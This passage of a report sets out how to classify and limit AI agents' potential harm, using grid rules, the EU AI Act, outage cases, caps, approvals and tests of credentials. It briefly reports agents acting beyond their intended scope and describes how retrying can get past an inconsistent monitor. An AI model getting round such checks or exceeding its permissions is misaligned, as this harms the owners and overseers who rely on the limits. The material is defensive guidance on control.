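The last recommendation matters for an inventory, because a plant can acquire an AI system by replacing a controller.

CISA also asks operators to compare false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a model checks 1,000 pumps a day, one of which has a real fault, and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy ones. Even if it never misses a fault, it raises about ten false alarms for each real one. If staff stop a pump at every alarm, the model causes about ten needless stoppages a day without any access to the controls. Staff may also learn to ignore the alarms and miss the real fault.

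The guidance is voluntary and offers no classes of its own. CISA observes that current international AI standards mostly suit office systems. CISA (2026) and five partner agencies announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* in a notice that lists accountability gaps and agents gaining extra privileges among the risks. NSA (2026) describes the document as a guide to the risks of AI agents in critical infrastructure, including defence. *Concept Note*, by Sheh and Stanley (2026) at NIST, proposes a version of the institute's AI risk framework for critical infrastructure, including industrial control systems.

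### How the North American grid rules classify equipment

Power companies in North America already have to classify their digital equipment by what its misuse could do to the grid. The requirement comes from a cybersecurity standard of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets mandatory rules for the high-voltage grid.

Version 5.1a of CIP-002 is in force, and version 8, NERC's *CIP-002-8*, will replace it. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved version 8 in March 2026, in its *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard CIP-002-8* (2026). Version 8 cannot take effect before version 7, which is due in 2028 according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). The main changes in version 8 concern control centres for transmission lines, and the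 thresholds below are the same in versions 5.1a and 8.

A company works through its control centres, substations, power stations and other assets, and looks for digital systems that could affect the grid within 15 minutes if they failed or someone misused them. NERC's definition does not allow the company to exclude a system because it has a back-up, just as a speed limiter cannot lower a robot's class. The company then rates each system's impact:

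| Impact | Examples of what qualifies |
|---|---|
| High | Control centres that balance supply and demand for at least 3,000 MW of generation |
| Medium | Systems that could affect at least 1,500 MW at one power station |
| Medium | Control centres for at least 1,500 MW of generation |
| Medium | Systems for equipment that supplies at least 1,000 MVAR of reactive power, which keeps voltage steady |
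| Medium | Systems for transmission equipment at 500 kV or above |
| Medium | Systems that automatically shed at least 300 MW of load |
| Low | Other systems at the assets the standard covers |

The rating determines which of NERC's other security standards apply, and the company must review it at least every 15 months. Companies still have duties for systems rated low, and FERC has approved a new version of another standard, CIP-003-11, which strengthens the protection of those systems.

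Load shedding means disconnecting customers on purpose when frequency or voltage falls, to keep the whole grid from collapsing. Its threshold is probably lower because it is a safeguard, and a fault could either cut off 300 MW of demand unnecessarily or leave it connected in an emergency.

The 1,500 MW threshold gives companies an incentive to divide control. Suppose a 2,000 MW power station has four equal units. If one system controls all four, it is medium impact. If each unit has a separate system, none of them reaches the threshold, because a fault in one can affect only 500 MW. This separation would offer less protection if all four systems ran the same AI model, since copies tend to fail together.

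The 15-minute test leaves out slower harm. An AI system that schedules maintenance could ruin a generator over several months by postponing repairs, but it might have no effect within 15 minutes. A reviewer has to assess such a system separately.

### Whether the rules cover the battery agent

The battery agent's 150,000 home batteries total 300 MW, exactly the threshold for automatic load shedding. Batteries respond in seconds, so the agent could affect the grid well within 15 minutes. If it could also switch them from charging to discharging, the swing would be 600 MW, because the grid would lose 300 MW of demand and gain 300 MW of supply.

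By size, the agent would be medium impact. However, the rule probably doesn't cover it:

- The load-shedding threshold applies only to systems that respond to low frequency or voltage under a regulated program. A home-battery agent that charges when electricity is cheap is doing something else.
- The generation threshold for power stations applies to a single site, and these batteries are in 150,000 homes.
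- The list of companies that must comply includes grid operators, power-station owners and some local utilities, but not aggregators, which pool small devices and control them together.

FERC's Order 2222 lets small energy resources take part in US wholesale electricity markets through aggregators, according to NERC's *Privacy and Security Impacts of DER and DER Aggregators* (2023). In *Cyber Security for Distributed Energy Resources and DER Aggregators* (2022), NERC expects aggregators to play a key role in the grid's reliability and security. Yet a 2022 NERC strategy document, quoted by Utility Dive, describes them as "not presently subject" to any of NERC's critical infrastructure standards. The list in version 8 still omits them.

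The answer could change if a local utility used the batteries in its own load-shedding program. The control system would then be medium impact if it could shed 300 MW without an operator starting it. If an operator had to start the shedding, the load-shedding criterion would not apply, although the system could disconnect just as much. The standard covers local utilities under this criterion only if they own the control system.

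An outside supplier's platform could therefore escape classification. In *Grid Transformation*, written for Texas's reliability body, Georgoulis warns that combined control and outside suppliers can significantly affect how companies classify their equipment. He recommends including suppliers' external systems in the assessment.

A reviewer can still apply the thresholds to a system that the rule leaves out. *Risk Assessment at the Edge* does this for groups of small customer-owned devices, because an attack on their shared control system could, at worst, severely damage the grid. An accurate entry for the battery agent would be "medium impact by size, probably not regulated".

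A reviewer can infer little about harm from the megawatt figure without knowing the size of the grid. A sudden change of 300 MW is 0.4% of demand on a 75,000 MW grid but 6% on a 5,000 MW island grid. If all the homes are in one city, local lines may overload first. Utility Dive also reports that the US Department of Energy judged in 2022 that an attack on distributed solar or batteries would have a "negligible impact" on grid reliability. That judgement is old, and the department expected the capacity of such resources to quadruple by 2025.

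The agent's reach also grows by 2 kW with each household that signs up, even if its software stays the same. A reviewer who approved it when it covered 10,000 homes, or 20 MW, would have approved a very different system from the one running now.

### The EU AI Act's infrastructure category

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems by intended purpose rather than by megawatts. A system is generally high-risk if its developer intends it as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs and design for human oversight, among other duties.

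These duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027. The new date is 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in products, such as lifts, that have their own EU safety laws.

The Act is unclear about what counts as a safety component. Its preamble describes components that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function, such as water-pressure monitors and, in cloud computing centres, fire-alarm controls. It excludes components used only for cybersecurity. On this reading, AI that monitors the pressure in a water main is high-risk, but AI that runs the pumps may not be, even though it has more reach. However, the Act's formal definition also includes components whose failure endangers people or property, so it could cover the AI that runs the pumps.

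The battery agent is a similar case. Its developer sells it to reduce electricity bills, so its intended purpose doesn't make it a safety component. But if switching 300 MW at the wrong moment could cause a blackout, someone could argue that its failure endangers people. The category has no size threshold to settle the question.

### One configuration change, many organisations

Cloud services and the internet's address system are also critical infrastructure, and many organisations may depend on the same supplier. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers that ran its software. The file called for 21 inputs when the software supplied only 20, and the computers crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers were affected. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff still had to repair many of the computers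 by hand.

Changing a setting can have indirect effects that a reviewer looking only at that setting would have little reason to expect. On 18 November 2025, the internet company Cloudflare changed some permissions in a database. The change caused a query to return duplicate rows, which doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare regularly copies to machines across its network. The file then exceeded a fixed limit in the software that handles web traffic, and many websites returned errors for about three hours.

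An outage can also disable the tools needed to end it. In October 2021, a maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another. A bug in the program meant to block such commands let this one through. The outage lasted about six hours, partly because it cut engineers off from their internal tools. A reviewer should count a configuration change as easy to reverse only if the recovery route works while the service is down.

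For a configuration channel, the most important measure is often how many organisations one change can affect. Suppose an agent manages settings for 10,000 companies, and monitoring detects a fault in 20 minutes. A faulty change affects all 10,000 if it goes to everyone within a minute, but only 100 if the deployment system updates 1% of them and then waits an hour. This limit holds only if the agent cannot skip the wait. Urgent updates often bypass such stages, and CrowdStrike's customers could delay new versions of its software but not its configuration files.

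These changes have no widely used equivalent of the grid's megawatt thresholds, but the EU's rules for reporting cyber incidents offer a starting point. A cloud provider must report any incident that makes its service completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. It must also report one that limits the service for more than an hour for over 5% of its EU users or over a million of them, whichever is fewer. If the 10,000 companies are all in the EU and have similar numbers of users, the agent could cause a reportable incident with a single change sent to every company, but a fault caught at the 1% stage would stay below the 5% threshold.

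## Setting limits from the class and checking that it stays true

When an agent's class is too high for the evidence and supervision available, its owner has five kinds of remedy. One is to reduce the damage the agent can do, for example by updating 1% of customers before the rest. The table ranks the remedies by how little they depend on the model behaving well.

| Remedy | For the accounts-payable agent | What it depends on |
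|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove the channel | Take away write access to suppliers' bank details | Nobody restoring the access |
| 2. Cap it outside the model | The bank refuses to send more than $900,000 a day | The bank's software, and whoever can raise the cap |
| 3. Add an independent monitor | Separate software blocks any payment whose account number differs from the signed contract | The monitor catching the error in time |
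| 4. Require approval | A clerk releases each payment | The clerk's attention, and what the clerk can see |
| 5. Instruct the model | "Never pay an unknown account" | The model |

The US military ranks safeguards in a similar order, from removing the hazard down to signs and procedures. The third and fourth places can swap. For example, a clerk who phones the supplier is a better check than a monitor that runs on the same model as the agent.

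### Removing and capping channels

Removing a channel works best when the agent seldom needs it. Suppose ten suppliers change their bank details each month, and a clerk takes ten minutes to verify and enter each change. The company takes on 100 minutes of work a month and closes a channel through which it could lose $4 million. The owner has to remove the permission as well as the tool, because the agent may find another way to use a login that still works.

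The agent needs the transfer channel to do its job, so the owner has to cap that channel instead. If a typical invoice is $4,000, a full day of 200 transfers comes to $800,000, so a daily cap of $900,000 would rarely block legitimate work. The cap would reduce the most that could be lost in a day from $10 million to $900,000. On the military's matrix, that lowers the severity from catastrophic to marginal and moves the index from 1 to 3, even if nothing else checks the transfers.

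The battery agent needs a different cap, because the danger comes from switching 150,000 batteries at once. Each battery could wait a random time of up to 15 minutes before carrying out a command. The 300 MW change would then happen at about 20 MW a minute, which gives the grid operator time to respond. The delay has to be in the battery's own controller, and the agent must not be able to update that controller.

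### Whether a bank's cap is an inherent limit

Under ISO 10218, only inherent limits such as small motors can put a robot in the lower class. A bank's cap is strictly an imposed limit. An employee can raise it in the bank's software, and it may have gaps, such as covering transfers but not direct debits. But it doesn't depend on the model, as long as the agent's login can't change it.

Simply counting the bank's cap would bring back the circular reasoning that the robot rule prevents. The car makers' treatment of external limits is a workable compromise. A reviewer can record both results, such as "index 1 without the bank's cap, index 3 with it", and examine the cap as thoroughly as index 1 requires.

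The money in an account is closer to an inherent limit. Suppose the owner gives the agent a separate account with no overdraft and brings its balance up to $900,000 each morning. A software error can't release more than that, because the money isn't there. The limit fails if the agent can also use the main account, or if someone sets up automatic top-ups for when the balance runs low.

Payment schemes can also enforce a spending cap outside the model. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes what this requires when an agent buys under a signed mandate in version 0.2 of Google's Agent Payments Protocol, released in April 2026. The seller and the payment companies have to check each purchase against the mandate instead of relying on what the agent reports. One mandate can cover several purchases only if its terms allow this and the total stays within its budget.

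### Monitors that give inconsistent answers

A monitor can block a payment that is within the cap but goes to the wrong account. If the monitor is a language model, it may not give the same answer every time. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, ran the same case repeatedly to test a classifier that allows or blocks the agent's actions. When the classifier allowed a case six times and blocked it four times, the company usually found that the policy or prompt was too vague.

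A monitor's inconsistency matters more when the agent can try again. If a monitor blocks a harmful action 40% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. The owner should therefore suspend the channel after one or two blocked attempts.

Cursor's classifier reviews only a small share of actions because two stronger controls, lists of approved commands and sandboxing (running code in an isolated environment), come first and cover many of them.

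### What approvals cost

Approval protects a company only while people read what they approve. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, asking for approval before every change produced about 1.5 requests per harmless run.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people respond to frequent approval requests. The company's coding agent, Claude Code, asks before each action unless the user changes the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them. It argues that requiring approval for every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone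 safer.

Anthropic sells the agent, so it has an interest in lighter rules. Its argument is reasonable for programming, which accounts for most of these sessions, because a programmer can test code before releasing it. It is weaker for payments, where an interruption may come after the money has been sent. The higher interruption rate is also ambiguous, since experienced users may attempt harder tasks.

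Owners should therefore require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse. At five minutes each, checking all 200 daily transfers would take three clerks, but if only 20 go to accounts the company has not paid before, one clerk can check those in 100 minutes. The company should use the bank's payment history to identify new accounts, because the agent can edit the supplier file. Checking only new accounts would miss a duplicate or inflated payment to a familiar one, so the company still needs the cap.

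An agent can also decide for itself when to stop and ask. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments. These requests depend on the model, so they rank at the bottom, with instructions.

Supervision by interruption also requires a working stop control. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 prominent agents it covered. Four others had no documented stop option even though they run autonomously. On some business platforms, the only options are to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment.

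### Testing what the credentials permit

A system's declared reach is what it can act on according to its documentation, and its effective reach is what it can actually act on. In 2026, agents from several AI laboratories acted on outside systems beyond their intended scope, so their effective reach was larger than their declared reach.

To find the effective reach, testers should use the agent's credentials directly, without the model. If the model declines to attempt a forbidden payment, the testers still don't know whether the bank would have sent it. For the accounts-payable agent, they could try the following with small sums and dummy accounts wherever possible:

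| Declared limit | Test |
|---|---|
| At most $50,000 per transfer | Send $50,001 between two of the company's own accounts |
| At most 200 transfers a day | Submit 201 transfers of one cent |
| Only suppliers on file | Pay a dummy account that is not on file |
| No use of the bank's website | Log in there with the agent's password |
| No control over its own limits | Try to raise the cap with the agent's login |
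| Finance can cut off access within an hour | Run an unannounced drill and time it |

If one of the forbidden actions succeeds, the limit may be enforced only in the payment tool. The reviewer should then add the channel that allowed the action to the inventory and work out the class again.

Reading the code that connects a model to its tools is a check that takes less work. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues score this code for the agent's impact and for human oversight, and demonstrate the method on applications built with the AutoGen framework. This could help a company decide which of its agents to examine first. But the code may not show, for example, what a bank lets someone with a login do.

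A control that is documented but not enforced should not lower the class. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They disagreed mostly where a document described a control, such as vulnerability scanning, but no file showed that it was enforced. After discussion, ambiguous cases got the lower score.

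### How far human raters agree

Two reviewers with the right facts may still choose different classes. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*, asked three groups of four car-safety practitioners to rate two events involving a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h. In one, the pod drove into a pedestrian or cyclist, and in the other, it braked when it shouldn't have.

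For the collision, the groups initially chose ASIL A, B and C. After some participants changed groups, two groups chose C and the third chose QM, the lowest class. The researchers then handed out rules that based severity on speed and the type of obstacle, and controllability on factors such as braking strength and distance. In the next round, the three groups still gave three different classes for each event. In the last round, they agreed only on the unwanted braking, which they all put at ASIL A. Even then, one group had rated its severity higher than the other two had, so it must have rated at least one other factor lower.

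The researchers had written no rules for exposure because they expected everyone to choose E4. For the collision, the groups disagreed more about exposure than about severity or controllability. The study was small, and people may have learned from each other between rounds, so it can't show precisely how much the rules helped.

Part of the problem, as *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) points out, is that engineers can rate exposure by either frequency or duration. A commuter might spend ten seconds of a half-hour drive joining the motorway. That is 0.6% of the time, or E2, but it happens on almost every drive, which makes it E4. If a failure at that moment could kill someone and the driver couldn't prevent it, rating exposure by duration gives ASIL B, while rating it by frequency gives ASIL D.

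The same person can also rate inconsistently over time. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) treats this variation, and variation between raters, as a reason to classify pessimistically.

Three later comparisons found closer agreement:

| Study | Raters | What they rated | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Two engineers per case | 3,000 car hazard cases | About 90% |
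| Aviv and colleagues | Eight people from universities and industry | 25 threats to agent payments | 92% |
| *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* | Two assessors | 30 security controls | 60%, and 97% within one level |

The engineers in Wu and colleagues' study had trained together on difficult examples, and they reviewed existing analyses of one type of malfunction. Khastgir's groups started with little more than a description of the pod.

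Aviv and colleagues had raters answer 21 narrow questions about each threat and calculated the severity band from the answers, rather than asking anyone to choose a class. This probably helped the raters agree, but the 92% agreement figure doesn't account for chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which does, was 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. With only 25 threats, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.52 to 0.98.

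For an agent, two reviewers should each rate every channel from the same inventory before they discuss their ratings. They should agree beforehand on what counts as one accident and how to measure exposure, since either choice can move the class by two steps or more. They should then compare the individual ratings as well as the final class, because opposite errors can cancel out. If they can't settle a difference, the higher class should stand until someone finds better evidence.

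### Language models as raters

A company might use a language model as the second reviewer to save money. Wu and colleagues' SAFARI benchmark, from September 2026, tests how well models do this for cars. Each case describes an unintended acceleration, along with the road, the weather, the speeds and who is nearby. The model rates severity, exposure and controllability.

The researchers tested nine models, each with two kinds of prompt, on 1,000 cases. They scored the results by macro-F1, on which a perfect score is 1. For each class, the F1 score combines the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of the true cases it found. Macro-F1 averages these scores across the classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

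| Rater | Macro-F1 on ASIL |
|---|---|
| Best language model (GPT-5.5) | 0.261 |
| Simple rule | 0.171 |
| Worst result from a language model | 0.113 |

The simple rule uses a few facts about the scene. For example, it rates severity S3 whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, and otherwise bases severity on the difference in speed. It beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

Asking the models to explain their reasoning step by step raised the share of ASIL A, B or C cases that they wrongly classed as QM from 14.9% with ordinary prompts to 41.0%. This error is more dangerous than choosing too high a class, because it removes the special safety requirements altogether.

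Models also rated some hazards too high, often because they misjudged controllability. In one case, a car was already slowing from 40 km/h with a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user 33 metres ahead. The experts thought nearly all drivers could avoid a collision and chose ASIL B. The model rated the event as almost uncontrollable, which led to ASIL D.

SAFARI covers only one malfunction, and newer models may do better. It doesn't test payments or records, but a reviewer of an agent has to make a similar judgment about controllability, namely whether someone would catch the error in time. The models were much better at identifying who was at risk, so they are useful for suggesting hazards a reviewer has missed, but a reviewer shouldn't lower a class on a model's advice.

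### What agents do in practice

Anthropic also used its model Claude as a rater to study how developers use its models in agents. Claude scored each call in a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Most of the calls were made around the start of 2026.

Claude classified only 0.8% of the actions as irreversible, such as emailing a customer. It identified at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, in 80% of cases and some human involvement in 73%. The 73% figure is an upper bound, because in Anthropic's own checks Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

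The 0.8% figure is reassuring about the average call, though it still amounts to about 8,000 actions in this sample. It also doesn't measure how many agents can do something irreversible. Almost half the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit files many times during one task. If a payment agent looks up 19 records and then sends one transfer, only 5% of its calls are irreversible, even though every task ends with an irreversible transfer.

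The customers' data also had no second rater. Anthropic couldn't inspect this data by hand for privacy reasons, although it checked the method on internal data where possible. It often couldn't tell real actions from tests, and it expects that many of the riskiest actions were security evaluations.

Developers publish little that would help a reviewer fill these gaps. Staufer and colleagues searched public sources up to the end of 2025 for eight kinds of safety information about each of the 30 agents they studied. They found nothing for 135 of the resulting 240 entries.

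| Public information | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Sandboxing or another form of isolation documented | 9 |
| No guardrails documented | 9 |
| No internal safety results | 25 |
| No information about third-party testing | 23 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |

The researchers gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four developers sent substantive comments. The index relies on what developers disclose rather than on tests of the agents, so a missing entry doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing. But missing entries do mean that a company buying one of these agents often can't classify it from public documents. Twenty of the 30 agents support the Model Context Protocol, so their reach depends partly on what each customer connects to them.

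### When to classify again

Khastgir, Sivencrona and colleagues describe the car makers' hazard analysis as static. A static class suits an agent badly, because its owner can extend its reach in minutes. These events should prompt a new review:

| Event | Example | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | A server the agent already uses adds a refund function | The inventory and the class of the new channel |
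| New credential or wider permissions | The agent gets a browser with the bank password saved | What the credential permits |
| New model | The supplier replaces the model with a newer version | Open-ended tools, failure tests and any monitor that uses the same model |
| More copies | The owner starts a second agent for another office | The total loss before intervention |
| Weaker safeguard | A manager raises the bank's cap or turns on automatic approval | The control category and the severity |
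| New reader | A payroll program starts importing the agent's spreadsheet | Indirect channels |

Copies are easy to overlook because each one has the same permissions as the first. If one accounts-payable agent can lose $1.25 million an hour, the severity is critical, but eight copies with the same flaw can lose $10 million an hour, which is catastrophic. If each payment needs a separate release and the safeguards qualify for control category 3, adding the eighth copy changes the index from 3 to 2. The original approval should therefore state that it covers at most seven copies.

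Owners can automate part of this work with a program outside the agent that compares the current tools, permissions, model version and number of copies with the approved list every night, and suspends the agent if anything differs. A nightly check may be too slow for tools, since a server can add one at any time. Blocking every tool that is not on the approved list is safer, because a new tool then stays unavailable until someone has classified it.
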